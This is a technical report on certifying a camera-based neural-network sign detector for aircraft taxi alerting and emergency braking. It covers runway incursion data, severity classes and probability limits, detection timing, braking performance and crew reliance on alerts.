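# Safety assessment of machine-learnt object detection in aircraft emergency braking and collision alerting

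## Braking and alerting on the ground, and how aircraft systems are assessed for safety

Safety assessment in civil aviation determines how each function of an aircraft can fail, how severe the effect would be, and therefore how rare the failure must be. Engineers developed the method for hardware and hand-written software, but aircraft designers now also want to use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. One early use they are considering is object detection, where a camera and a neural network (a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers set by training) detect a sign, an obstacle or another aircraft, and an onboard computer then warns the crew or applies the brakes. The ground is an obvious place to try this because crews still find their way around airports largely by eye.

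### What goes wrong on taxiways and runways

A taxiing crew follows painted lines, signs, lights and a controller's spoken instructions. The crew can take a wrong turn, enter a one-way taxiway from the wrong end, or roll onto a runway that another aircraft is about to use. The last is a runway incursion, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines as the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway.

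US airports recorded 1,758 runway incursions in fiscal year 2024. Nearly 62% were pilot deviations, in which a pilot breaks a rule or departs from an instruction, according to figures from the Department of Transportation's inspector general cited in Ryan's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*. The FAA counted over 1,600 incursions in 2025, about 1% fewer than the year before, but those in its two most serious categories, which cover near-collisions and events with a significant risk of collision, rose 44%. That was probably a rise from nine events to 13, so a few more or fewer would change the percentage considerably. It is unclear from the FAA's notice whether 2025 means the fiscal or calendar year, so its total can't be reliably compared with the 1,758.

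Less is known about why runway incursions happen than about how many there are. The inspector general's audit found that the FAA had no integrated way of analysing its incursion data, as the trade outlet AIN reported in *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025). There is some evidence that airport layout is a factor. In *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report*, Healey, Debban and colleagues (2026) trace the FAA's research on layout to an earlier study that linked nonstandard taxiway geometry with more incursions. The resulting programme has mapped 19,207 incursions since fiscal year 2008, and since 2024 it has assigned them to individual runway entrances instead of broad "hot spots" (AIN, 2026).

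An incident at Chicago Midway on 25 February 2025 shows how a competent crew can fail to recognise a runway. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, a controller told the crew of a Flexjet business jet to cross one runway and stop short of the next, 31C. The day was clear, but the low sun hampered the view to the right. The crew recalled no signs or markings at the first runway, which looked to them about as wide as a taxiway, and they crossed it without recognising it. The captain then mistook 31C for the first runway. A Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 was about to land on 31C. At about 100 feet, its first officer saw that the jet was not going to stop and called for a go-around, and the 737 passed less than 200 feet behind the jet. Photographs from the airport show white-on-red signs on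 both sides of the line where the jet should have held.

On 22 March 2026, a regional jet flying for Air Canada struck a fire truck just after landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport. A controller had cleared the truck to cross the runway. Both pilots died and 39 other people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The investigation has not yet determined a cause, but its preliminary findings include many details about the equipment that should have helped.

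### Conventional protections and where they stand

LaGuardia is one of 35 major US airports with ASDE-X, a surveillance system that combines radar with signals from transponders, the radio units that transmit the identity and position of aircraft and vehicles. The fire trucks had no transponders. Using radar alone, the system could not distinguish the vehicles in the convoy, and their symbols intermittently merged on the controllers' display, according to WTOP News' *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia* (2026). The system therefore "did not predict a potential conflict", according to investigators quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*, and no alarm sounded in the tower. Separate red lights at the runway entrance did work, but the truck drove past them. They stayed lit until about three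 seconds before the impact, when by design they go out for the arriving aircraft.

The FAA is extending this kind of protection to smaller airports. Its Surface Awareness Initiative gives controllers a live map built from ADS-B signals, which aircraft and vehicles use to broadcast their positions. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026) dates the hundredth of 220 planned installations to the start of September 2026, and AVweb's *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push* gives a target of 44 more by the end of the year. The agency also has money to fit transmitters to about 1,900 of its own vehicles. According to the FAA, at airports with surface surveillance, a vehicle without a transmitter appears on the controller's screen as a blue diamond with no identity. The FAA also wants Approach Runway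 Verification, which alerts tower controllers to an aircraft lined up with the wrong surface, at more than 500 airports. By the end of 2026, it plans to have the Runway Incursion Device, which reminds controllers that a runway is occupied or closed, at 74 airports.

Most of these systems inform a controller, who then has only seconds to reach the right crew by radio. Some aircraft carry their own aid, such as Honeywell's Runway Awareness and Advisory System, which compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored airport map and calls out the runway ahead. With position data, a vehicle that does not broadcast may be hard to identify, and a stored map can be out of date. A camera captures the airport's current state, although low sun like that at Midway may impair its view as much as a pilot's.

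### The aircraft emergency braking system

The main example of a learnt alternative is the aircraft emergency braking system, or AEBS. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, devised it as a case study in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, revised its architecture and corrected part of its safety analysis in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). A forward-facing camera feeds a neural network trained to find No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew, or brakes, when the taxiing aircraft comes near the area behind such a sign. It is meant to stop aircraft from entering a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway, or leaving the pavement onto an intersecting road. It would not have covered the Midway case, which involved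 runway holding signs. The AEBS is a research case that no manufacturer sells, but it is useful because the researchers worked through in detail the steps a real applicant would face.

### The steps of a safety assessment

For large aeroplanes, the legal basis for safety assessment is rule 25.1309, which has the same number in the American and European certification codes. It essentially requires that the worse the effect of a failure, the less probable the failure must be. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Safran and other firms, describes the standards that support this rule. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and systems, and ARP4761 covers their safety assessment. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes both and issued the current revisions, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, in December 2023.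 At the level below, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. These standards are not law, but the authorities accept them as ways to show compliance with it.

Safety assessment begins with the functional hazard assessment, before engineers fix the system's architecture. They list what the aircraft and each of its systems are supposed to do, then consider what happens if each function is lost or operates wrongly. For example, wheel brakes can fail to act on command or act without one. Any such state that adversely affects the aircraft or the people in it is a failure condition, aviation's term for a hazard. Engineers classify each failure condition by its worst credible effect, which depends on the phase of operation. Sudden braking is a nuisance at walking pace but could cause an accident in the middle of a take-off run. The class determines how probable the failure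 condition is allowed to be and how rigorous development must be.

The preliminary system safety assessment then tests a proposed architecture against those limits, usually with a fault tree, a logic diagram that shows which combinations of lower-level failures produce a failure condition. For example, a hypothetical warning system stops working if either its sensor or its computer fails, with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Because both probabilities are small, the probability of losing the warning is approximately their sum, 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is within a limit of 10⁻³. If the designer fits two complete channels, so that the crew loses the warning only when both fail in the same hour, the channels' failure probabilities multiply to about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently, which they do not if they share a power supply or a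 design error.

Engineers work up the tree to check that the failure rates they expect of the parts keep the whole system within its limit. They also work down it to divide that limit among the parts, and each share becomes a requirement on whoever builds that part.

The last step is verification, which ARP4761A calls the system safety assessment. Engineers repeat the analysis using real evidence from the finished design. They confirm that the hardware meets its allotted failure rates and that the developers of every item worked with the rigour its level required. If a number is worse than planned, the architecture or the allocation has to change.

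### Severity classes, probability limits and assurance levels

The table shows the usual scheme for large aeroplanes. The probability limits follow the guidance for rule 25.1309 (the FAA's AC 25.1309-1B and its European equivalent, AMC 25.1309). The last column gives the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, the most rigorous, to E. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five levels to the five severity classes in the same way.

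| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
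| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Each figure in the third column is a quantitative safety objective. A minor failure condition may occur on average once in a thousand flight hours, and a catastrophic one once in a billion, which is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. For minor conditions the figure is mostly a reference value, because the European guidance does not require an applicant to prove it by calculation.

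Limits for small aeroplanes depend on the class of aircraft. The FAA's traditional guidance sets the limit for a catastrophic failure condition at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for the lightest single-engined class and 10⁻⁹ for commuter aircraft. Assurance levels also vary with the type of aircraft. The FAA's roadmap suggests that level D may be enough on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. Assurance levels also depend on architecture, so a part may receive a lower level than the function it serves if another part can contain its failure.

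### Why hardware gets a probability and software does not

Nobody can predict when a particular sensor or circuit board will fail, but a large number of them fail at a fairly steady rate. A manufacturer can run many units, count the failures and state a probability of failure per hour. Two identical sensors will seldom fail in the same hour, so adding a second one helps a lot.

Software does not wear out, but a programming error is present from the first day. Every copy on every aircraft produces the same wrong result in the same circumstances, so a second computer running the same program does not protect against the error. There is also no good way to estimate a rate for errors that nobody has found yet. As Pai explains, the guidelines for software and programmable hardware deliberately avoid failure probabilities and prescribe a disciplined process for finding and correcting development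 errors. Developers write requirements, trace each one up to the requirement it serves and down to the code that implements it, then review and test the result, with more scrutiny at level A than at level D. By the same logic, recommended practice excludes errors in conventional software from the fault tree. Severity determines both the probability limit and the assurance level, but the two are never combined in one calculation.

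### Training, and the errors that remain after it

The established methods still apply to a trained network's hardware and software, which are ordinary, but the difficulty is with the function the network has learnt. In supervised learning, developers collect examples labelled by people. Here, the examples are images, and the labels show whether and where each one contains a No Entry sign. Training automatically adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The AEBS is trained before it enters service, and its weights then stay fixed. The FAA calls such a system "learned". It calls a system that keeps changing in operation "learning", and regards such systems as a matter for research.

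The network's performance in service depends on how well it handles images that were not in its training data. This ability is called generalisation. It is never perfect, and Delseny and colleagues give three reasons. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the true relation between image and sign. The training images are only a sample of all possible images. The fitting procedure may also stop at a good setting when a better one exists.

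The detector (the network as implemented on board) can make two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it fails to report an object that is in the image. A false positive is a report of an object that is not there. Either error may not reach the crew, because the system can combine the results of several images before it acts. A false alert is an unjustified warning or braking command that does reach the crew.

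How often errors occur depends on where and when the aircraft operates, so developers must describe those conditions in an operational design domain. For a sign detector, this would cover conditions such as daylight and darkness, rain, the height of the sun, the distance to the sign and the dirt on it. Pai adds that it should state how often each kind of input occurs, which is much harder to establish than the range of inputs.

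### Deterministic, and still wrong some of the time

A neural network whose weights are fixed is deterministic, as Pai explains. The same image always produces the same answer, so if the network gets an image wrong once, it will get it wrong every time. In this respect it behaves like software with a bug. For such a network, Pai's account is more exact than that of Delseny and colleagues, who call machine learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" in contrast to classical programs. The uncertainty comes from training, which leaves errors that nobody can list, and from not knowing which image the camera will capture next.

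That second source makes a probability possible after all. Pai defines the failure probability of a trained model as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the relative frequency with which x occurs in operation, and 1(x) equals one if the model's answer to x is wrong and zero if it is right. For a detector that answers yes or no, this is also its generalisation error, the expected error rate on inputs from real operating conditions.

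Suppose a detector finds the sign in every image taken in ordinary light but misses it in one image out of five when the sun is low. If low sun accounts for 5% of its images, its miss rate is 1%. On a route where low sun accounts for 30%, the same detector with unchanged weights has a miss rate of 6%. A sensor's failure rate also varies with heat and vibration, but the operating conditions are half of the definition of the detector's failure rate. An assessor can therefore learn very little from a figure for the network alone, without the mix of conditions behind it.

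Machine-learnt components are also difficult to assure as software. The FAA points out that traceability is lost because a designer cannot derive thousands of weights from a requirement or show that a given weight serves one. In its roadmap, the FAA accepts the existing method of assigning an assurance level as a starting point for learnt systems, but judges existing software and hardware guidance inadequate for the rest of the process. Standards for machine learning are still being written.

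Pai gives the machine-learnt component (the trained model together with its hardware, software, pre-processing and post-processing) both an assurance level and a quantitative safety objective. He includes its malfunction in the fault tree alongside the hardware failures, classed as insufficient performance, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. He expects regulators to require something similar. The step is reasonable, but it relies on a quantity that nobody can calculate, because the exact frequencies of real inputs are unknown. Developers can only estimate it from test images, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those images resemble the airports where the aircraft will taxi.

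## From camera to brakes: the signal path and the time available

An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots may be only 85 metres from a No Entry sign when the AEBS can first detect it. Within that distance, the system has to find the sign and warn the crew, and the crew has to stop the aircraft. The system has a single channel, so a fault at any step between the camera and the brakes can make the whole system fail.

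### The signal path

The path begins with a forward-facing video camera fixed to the aircraft. If the camera stops working, the fault is easy to notice, but it can also keep sending pictures that are blurred, badly aimed or late. A frozen picture is a particular problem because the detector is deterministic, so if the picture freezes before the sign comes into view, the detector keeps reporting "no sign". Pai excludes such faults by assuming that the camera is calibrated, firmly mounted and working normally. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), a study of the system's predecessor, also leaves out the camera, because engineers can certify it with existing methods. That is reasonable for the electronics, but those methods don't establish how much blur or dirt a particular network can tolerate. Someone has to measure that tolerance and turn it into a requirement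 on the camera.

Pre-processing turns the video signal into a sequence of still images like those used in training. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes the first version of the sign classifier, for which each picture was shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. A pre-processing fault could distort the images, drop some or put them in the wrong order. Pai assumes that pre-processing adds nothing unwanted, and that data arrive intact and in order all the way to the cockpit warning. He proposes relaxing the pre-processing assumptions in future work.

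The detector takes one image at a time and reports whether it contains a No Entry sign, without using earlier images. It can fail by missing a sign, reporting one that is not there, or answering too late. The first sign classifier had to process each image within 100 milliseconds, but its developers tested the network on a PC instead of the flight hardware, so its speed on board is unproven.

Detection confirmation takes twelve of these answers and treats a sign as present if enough of them, in any order, are detections (six in the version Pai chooses). The 2024 paper by Dmitriev and colleagues calls this step tracking, a name Pai rejects. A true tracker would follow one object from image to image and check that its position changed plausibly, whereas this rule only counts detections. Even when it works as written, the rule can therefore leave a real sign unconfirmed after too many misses,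 or confirm a sign that does not exist after enough false positives.

The braking controller, which is conventional software, receives the confirmation and sends a proximity alert to the flight warning system or an activation signal to the brakes. An error in its logic could suppress a justified alert or produce an unjustified one. The confirmation Pai describes is a yes or no and doesn't include distance. Unless the controller gets the distance from another source, it can't distinguish a sign 80 metres ahead from one 150 metres ahead, and a detector that worked at very long range would cause early warnings.

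The flight warning system then shows or sounds the alert in the cockpit. It can fail to pass on a correct alert, or give one that the controller never sent. The brakes can fail even when every earlier stage has worked. Werfelman reports in *‘Brakes Aren’t Working’* (2025) on a Boeing 737 whose autobrakes failed, leaving the crew unable to stop before the paved overrun area beyond the runway. The cause was improper maintenance.

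### Where the learnt component ends

In the 2024 design, the machine-learnt component was effectively just the detector. The braking controller handled confirmation, and there was no separate pre-processing. Pai added pre-processing and put both it and confirmation inside the component. Moving confirmation into the component changes who is responsible for a missed sign, even if the onboard calculations stay the same.

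If the detector finds a sign in only three of twelve images and no warning follows, the 2024 fault tree classifies the event as the controller's failure to track the sign, caused by the detector's misses. But the controller applied its rule correctly, and a test of its software would find no fault. Under Pai's boundary, the same event is a malfunction of the learnt component, where the weakness actually is.

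Pai's boundary also makes the component easier to judge. The detector produces a result for every image, and a single miss usually does no harm. With confirmation included, the component produces one result for each approach to a sign, which engineers can compare directly with a limit on missed signs per flight. The boundary also keeps together the number of detections needed for confirmation and the network's permitted miss rate, which are closely linked. If a separate controller team raised the number of detections from six to eight to reduce false alerts, a network that had met its requirement could leave too many signs unconfirmed.

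### Why there are twelve images

Pai gives four values from the 2024 design: a maximum taxi speed of 30 knots (15.43 m/s), a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, and a maximum distance of 85 metres from which the system must detect the sign. He does not repeat how these lead to a sequence of twelve images, but the main steps can be reconstructed.

An aircraft that brakes at a constant deceleration a from a speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop:

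15.43² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19.8 m

While the pilot reacts, the aircraft continues at full speed:

15.43 × 3 ≈ 46.3 m

The alert must therefore come at least 66.1 metres before the sign. If detection starts at 85 metres, 18.9 metres remain for it, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds. More generally, for a detection distance D and a reaction time r, the time available is

t = D/v − r − v/2a

With the published values, this is 5.51 − 3 − 1.29, or 1.22 seconds.

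Twelve images in that time imply a rate of about ten a second, though Pai does not state the rate. The requirements for the first sign classifier offer some support, since they called for a camera producing at least ten images a second. Schumann lists the same figure in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*. However, the classifier's developers say they chose their system-level numbers arbitrarily, so ten a second may just be a convenient value that later designs kept.

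At this rate there is almost no time to spare. If the camera takes its first image at exactly 85 metres, it takes the twelfth 1.1 seconds later, and the detector may need another 0.1 seconds to process it. That leaves 0.02 seconds for the controller and the warning system to respond and for the brakes to reach full force. The first classifier's requirements allowed a detection latency of up to half a second, in which an aircraft at 30 knots moves 7.7 metres. Confirmation may come sooner if the early images contain enough detections. But the calculation leaves no margin at the stopping point, because an aircraft that uses all the available distance stops with its camera level with the sign.

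The twelve images are similar, because the aircraft moves only about 17 metres while the camera takes them and the sign becomes about a quarter taller in the picture. A faster camera would supply more images, but they would be even more alike.

### Detection from 85 metres

The time available also depends heavily on how far away the network can detect a sign. The first classifier had to recognise signs less than 75 metres away. At that distance, the AEBS would have under 0.6 seconds, enough for five images.

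The distance at which a system can detect a sign depends partly on how many pixels high the sign is in the image. The first classifier's network had to find signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, and the system had to cover 20 degrees to the left and right. If a single image 128 pixels wide covers that whole view, a sign 10 pixels high at 75 metres would have to be about four metres tall, several times the height of a real one. Such an image can't meet all the requirements, perhaps because the numbers were chosen arbitrarily. A working system would need larger images, which take longer to process, or a narrower view, which signs at the side would leave sooner.

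The images used for development have to cover the same distances. The 2023 sign classifier was a variant meant to support cockpit warnings or automatic braking, but its data requirements specified images taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign. An aircraft travelling at 30 knots cannot stop within 16 metres, even if it brakes immediately at 6 m/s². Good results at such short distances are therefore poor evidence that a network would detect a sign at 85 metres.

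### How hard a transport aircraft can brake

The deceleration is the most doubtful of the four values, because none of the figures below reaches 6 m/s². According to the reference article *Deceleration on the Runway*, autobrakes, which slow an aircraft at a preset rate, usually provide 3 to 6 knots per second (about 1.5 to 3.1 m/s²), and maximum manual braking can reach 10 knots per second (about 5.1 m/s²). The FlightGear wiki's *Airliner brake performance* gives typical averages of 3 to 4 m/s² for airliners braking as hard as they can, and 3.62 m/s² for an Airbus A380. The wiki page is a weak source, written for flight-simulation hobbyists and based partly on videos of brake tests, but its figures fall within the same range.

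Tyre friction offers another check on the 6 m/s² figure. At that deceleration, or 0.61 g, the brakes have to produce a horizontal force equal to 61% of the aircraft's weight. Brakes and anti-skid systems can't use all the friction available to the tyres. A relation from a NASA report, which a pilots' forum user quotes in tribo (2011), *Braking system efficiency*, puts the usable share at 70% when the maximum friction coefficient is above 0.7. Reaching 6 m/s² would then take a maximum coefficient of about 0.87, even if braked wheels carried the aircraft's whole weight. Nose wheels usually have no brakes, so the real requirement is higher, probably near the limit of a good dry surface.

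Wet surfaces are much worse. For a maximum coefficient μ of 0.7 or less, the same relation gives a usable coefficient of

0.2μ + 0.7μ²

If water reduces μ to 0.4, an illustrative value, the usable coefficient is about 0.19 and the deceleration about 1.9 m/s². Wet friction tends to improve at lower speeds, so a taxiing aircraft may brake better than one that has just landed. However, according to a working group's white paper published by the FAA (2019), braking friction varies significantly for the same type and depth of contamination, and can be lower than the FAA's model predicts.

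The table shows what these decelerations would mean for the AEBS at a fixed speed of 30 knots, with detection starting at 85 metres. The last column assumes that the system brakes immediately, with no pilot reaction.

| Case | Deceleration (m/s²) | Braking distance (m) | Time to detect, pilot brakes (s) | Time to detect, immediate automatic braking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEBS case study | 6.0 | 20 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
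| Maximum manual braking | 5.1 | 23 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| A380 brake test | 3.6 | 33 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Low end of hard-braking averages | 3.0 | 40 | None | 2.9 |
| Wet surface, illustrative | 1.9 | 63 | None | 1.4 |
| Gentlest usual autobrake setting | 1.5 | 77 | None | 0.5 |

At a deceleration of 3 m/s², reaction and braking together take about 86 metres, one more than the system has. The pilot would pass the sign even if the network detected it instantly, so improving the network's accuracy at 85 metres would not help.

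If the aircraft brakes at 3 m/s², either detection from about 105 metres or a speed limit of about 26 knots would restore the 1.2 seconds. The published case assumes the highest taxi speed, which is pessimistic, and the highest deceleration, which is optimistic. At 20 knots, an aircraft braking at 3 m/s² would have about 3.5 seconds for detection.

Aviation rules for take-off and landing are stricter about such assumptions. The FAA's *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998) requires manufacturers to determine take-off performance on wet runways, calculate stopping distances for rejected take-offs and landings with worn brakes, and allow for the time a pilot needs to carry out a rejected take-off. The AEBS calculation allows for the pilot's time, but its single maximum deceleration can't represent both a dry taxiway and a wet one. A real applicant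 would probably have to choose the detection distance for the worst surface the system is meant to work on, or limit its use to conditions in which the aircraft can stop.

### What automatic braking gains

Removing the pilot's three seconds increases the window at 6 m/s² from 1.2 to 4.2 seconds, enough for about 42 images at ten a second. On the illustrative wet surface, immediate automatic braking would still leave 1.4 seconds, slightly more than with a pilot braking in the published case.

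The gain depends on braking without waiting for the pilot. The braking variant of the first sign classifier was to warn the crew, then brake if they did not react, and the pilot could override it. If such a system waits the full three seconds, it brakes at the same point as an attentive pilot would. This protects against a pilot who does not respond, but gives the system no extra time to find the sign. A shorter wait would gain some time, but the system would sometimes brake before the pilot had a fair chance to respond. Immediate braking would turn every false confirmation into a sudden stop, which is itself a hazard. Pai leaves automatic braking out of his analysis and derives requirements only for the warning.

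Part of the longer window may also be unusable, because a sign beside the taxiway moves towards the edge of the picture as the aircraft approaches. With a view of 20 degrees to each side, a sign 15 metres to the side of the camera's path leaves the picture when the aircraft is about 41 metres short of the sign. At 30 knots, this shortens the window from 4.2 seconds to about 2.8.

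## Hazards, severity and the probability budget

The AEBS can fail by doing nothing when the crew needs it, or by acting when nothing is wrong. Dmitriev and colleagues rated its failure conditions in a 2024 assessment, and the table below gives the ratings as Pai reports them. Pai does not cover braking, so the last two rows have no ratings.

| Failure condition | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
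| Alert function lost, crew unaware | The computer stops and no fault message appears | Minor |
| Alert missing while the system is running | The detector misses the sign in seven of twelve images | Minor |
| False alert | The detector reports a sign where there is only a red panel | Minor |
| No braking when needed | The crew does not react and the brakes stay off | No rating |
| Braking when not needed | A false confirmation stops the aircraft on an open taxiway | No rating |

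The system's failure to alert or brake does harm only if the crew has already made a mistake. A false alert or unwanted braking can occur without any crew error, on any of the thousands of uneventful taxis between real emergencies.

### The pilot as the primary barrier

The minor ratings depend on the pilot, who is responsible for seeing the No Entry sign and slowing down with or without an AEBS. Pai therefore treats the system as an additional layer of protection, useful for example when the crew is distracted. If it fails, an attentive crew still stops in time and the aircraft loses only a little of its safety margin. This fits the definition of a minor failure condition, for which the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

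That reasoning suits a crew that has never had an AEBS better than one that has taxied with it for a year and come to expect a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that an unaided crew overlooks one No Entry sign in 1,000 and the AEBS fails to warn of one in 5,000. If the two failures are independent, both occur at one sign in five million. If the crew then starts to overlook ten times as many signs, the combined rate rises to one in 500,000. That is still 500 times lower than the unaided crew's rate, so on average even heavy reliance would not cancel the benefit.

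However, an average over all conditions can obscure a higher risk in bad ones. In low sun, the same crew might overlook one sign in 100 unaided and one in ten when relying on the system. If the detector confirms only half the signs in that light, the crew and detector will both miss one sign in 20, five times as many as the crew would miss without AEBS. The Midway crew failed to recognise a runway in this kind of light.

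Crew reliance on the alert also affects the severity rating. A functional hazard assessment considers the effect of a failure once it has happened. If the alert is absent and the crew has stopped looking carefully, the loss of safety margin is probably more than slight. A major rating would lower the probability limit a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts reliance but not overreliance, meaning reliance that leaves the user unable to oversee the system. Applicants have to test that users can still oversee it. For the AEBS, a convincing test would put crews who have used it for months into a simulator and disable the alert without telling them. No such crews exist because the AEBS is only a research case, so for now the minor rating is a design assumption unsupported by data.

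### How many false alerts a crew would get

A limit of 10⁻³ false alerts per flight hour allows one in every 250 flights, given the four-hour flights that the case study assumes. If crews head for a prohibited area once in 10,000 flights (again an illustrative figure), they would get 40 false alerts for every justified one. Pilots who learn that the alert is usually wrong will respond to it more slowly, and the system's timing leaves no margin for that delay.

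Correct detections of real signs could cause far more unnecessary alerts than false detections. The case study assumes that an aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight on average. In nearly all of these encounters, the crew will have seen the sign and will be turning away from it or taxiing past. If the braking controller issued an alert for every confirmed sign, even a perfect detector would lead to two alerts per flight on average, almost all of them unnecessary. The controller therefore needs other information, such as the aircraft's speed, its path and whether the pilot is already braking. Pai mentions the controller's decision logic but does not specify it.

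The minor rating may still be right for both kinds of unnecessary alert, since one false alert at taxi speed adds only slightly to the crew's workload. The harm builds up over many flights, and a method that rates each failure condition by its immediate effect can easily overlook it. Other rules cover part of this gap. For example, Rule 25.1322, on crew alerting in large aeroplanes, requires a design that prevents inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, regardless of the severity of a single one.

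### More authority, higher severity

Having a pilot does less to justify a low rating when the system can act without one. In their 2023 study of the runway sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues describe three variants of the detector, each with a different assurance level.

| Variant | What it does | DAL | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Shows the pilot which signs it has detected | D | The pilot keeps watching and has full control |
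| Safety monitor | Supports cockpit warnings or automatic braking in hazardous situations | C | It has more autonomy and its failures matter more |
| Autonomy | Supplies sign data to a system that taxis the aircraft by itself | B or A, depending on the aircraft category | Its output contributes directly to control and to preventing runway incursions |

The AEBS alert is a cockpit warning about a hazardous situation, which would put it in the middle row, but its minor rating corresponds to level D. The difference probably arises because the middle variant includes braking, and its rating follows the more severe of its two functions. The type of sign does not fully explain the difference. The 2023 study gives the example of crossing a holding position without permission, which is more dangerous than entering a one-way taxiway, but Schumann describes the same variant as making emergency stops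 for "do-not-enter" signs.

If so, level D is defensible only for an AEBS that issues alerts but cannot brake. Alerting and braking rely on the same detection confirmation, so the learnt component would have to meet the stricter of the two requirements. Pai's figures therefore suit an alert-only product, and a manufacturer who later connected the brakes would have to redo the assessment.

Severity also cannot be judged from formal authority alone, as another hypothetical system shows. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, assess a landing aid called the Smart Eye. Its neural networks look for runway lights, surfaces and markings in poor visibility, and it tells the pilot which ones it has found. The pilot decides whether to continue the descent.

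If the Smart Eye finds nothing by the height at which the pilot must decide whether to land, the pilot goes around and the failure is rated minor. Losing the reference objects below that height is major, and losing them in the last 100 feet is hazardous, although the pilot's response is still to go around. Although the Smart Eye does not operate the controls, matching a detected object to the wrong known object is rated catastrophic, the same as the loss of an aircraft, because the pilot cannot notice the error and will follow the guidance.

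This case differs from the AEBS in whether the pilot can check the system by looking out of the window. A taxiing crew usually can on a clear day, but the data requirements for the 2023 sign classifier included fog, rain and snow. If an AEBS were meant for such conditions, crews would need it most when they were least able to check it, and a rating based on the pilot's eyesight would need separate justification for poor visibility.

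The rating also determines whether a learnt system can be approved at all. EASA will at first accept only learnt components that contain no level A or B items, which excludes the autonomous variant. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter manufacturer Leonardo, likewise limits its proposed process to systems whose failures are major at worst. Research has started on the higher levels, and the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) covers a level A system.

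### Unwanted braking

At taxi speed, unwanted braking is worse than an unwanted alert. The deceleration assumed for the AEBS, about 0.6 g, stops the aircraft from 30 knots in 2.6 seconds. Cabin crew are often standing during taxi, and such a stop could throw them down the aisle. The possible injuries fit the major class better than the minor one. An aircraft taxiing close behind might not stop in time, and an aircraft that stops halfway across an active runway is an obstacle to the next landing.

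Unwanted braking during take-off could be catastrophic. The decision speed, V1, is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to abandon the take-off and still stop on the runway. Braking after V1 can leave the aircraft without enough speed to fly or enough runway to stop. ARP4761, the safety assessment standard, has long used the wheel brakes of a fictional airliner as its worked example. The example limits unwanted braking of all wheels after V1 to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, and braking that locks all wheels before V1 to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. These match the catastrophic and hazardous limits, respectively, for a five-hour flight.

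No camera-based detector is likely to meet such a figure alone, so the designer has to prevent its output from reaching the brakes at speed. The obvious way is an interlock that blocks AEBS braking above, say, 40 knots. An aircraft accelerating at 2 m/s² passes that speed about ten seconds into the take-off roll, and before then it can stop easily. The interlock could also disable AEBS braking whenever the pilot sets take-off thrust, but this would remove the protection from a crew that mistakenly began its take-off on a taxiway. The braking variant of the sign classifier lets the pilot override a stop, which helps at taxi speed, but near V1 the pilot would need to recognise the fault and release the brakes within a second or two.

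By a rough calculation, the interlock may fail to block at most one in 2,500 of the false braking commands that occur during the take-off roll. This assumes that false commands arise at 10⁻³ per hour, the rate allowed for a minor failure condition, and that the roll lasts about 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours. One command then falls within the roll in every 100,000 take-offs. The catastrophic limit for a four-hour flight is 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is 2,500 times lower. Good hardware can meet this requirement if it is independent of the AEBS. An interlock that took its speed data from the AEBS computer could fail together with the AEBS.

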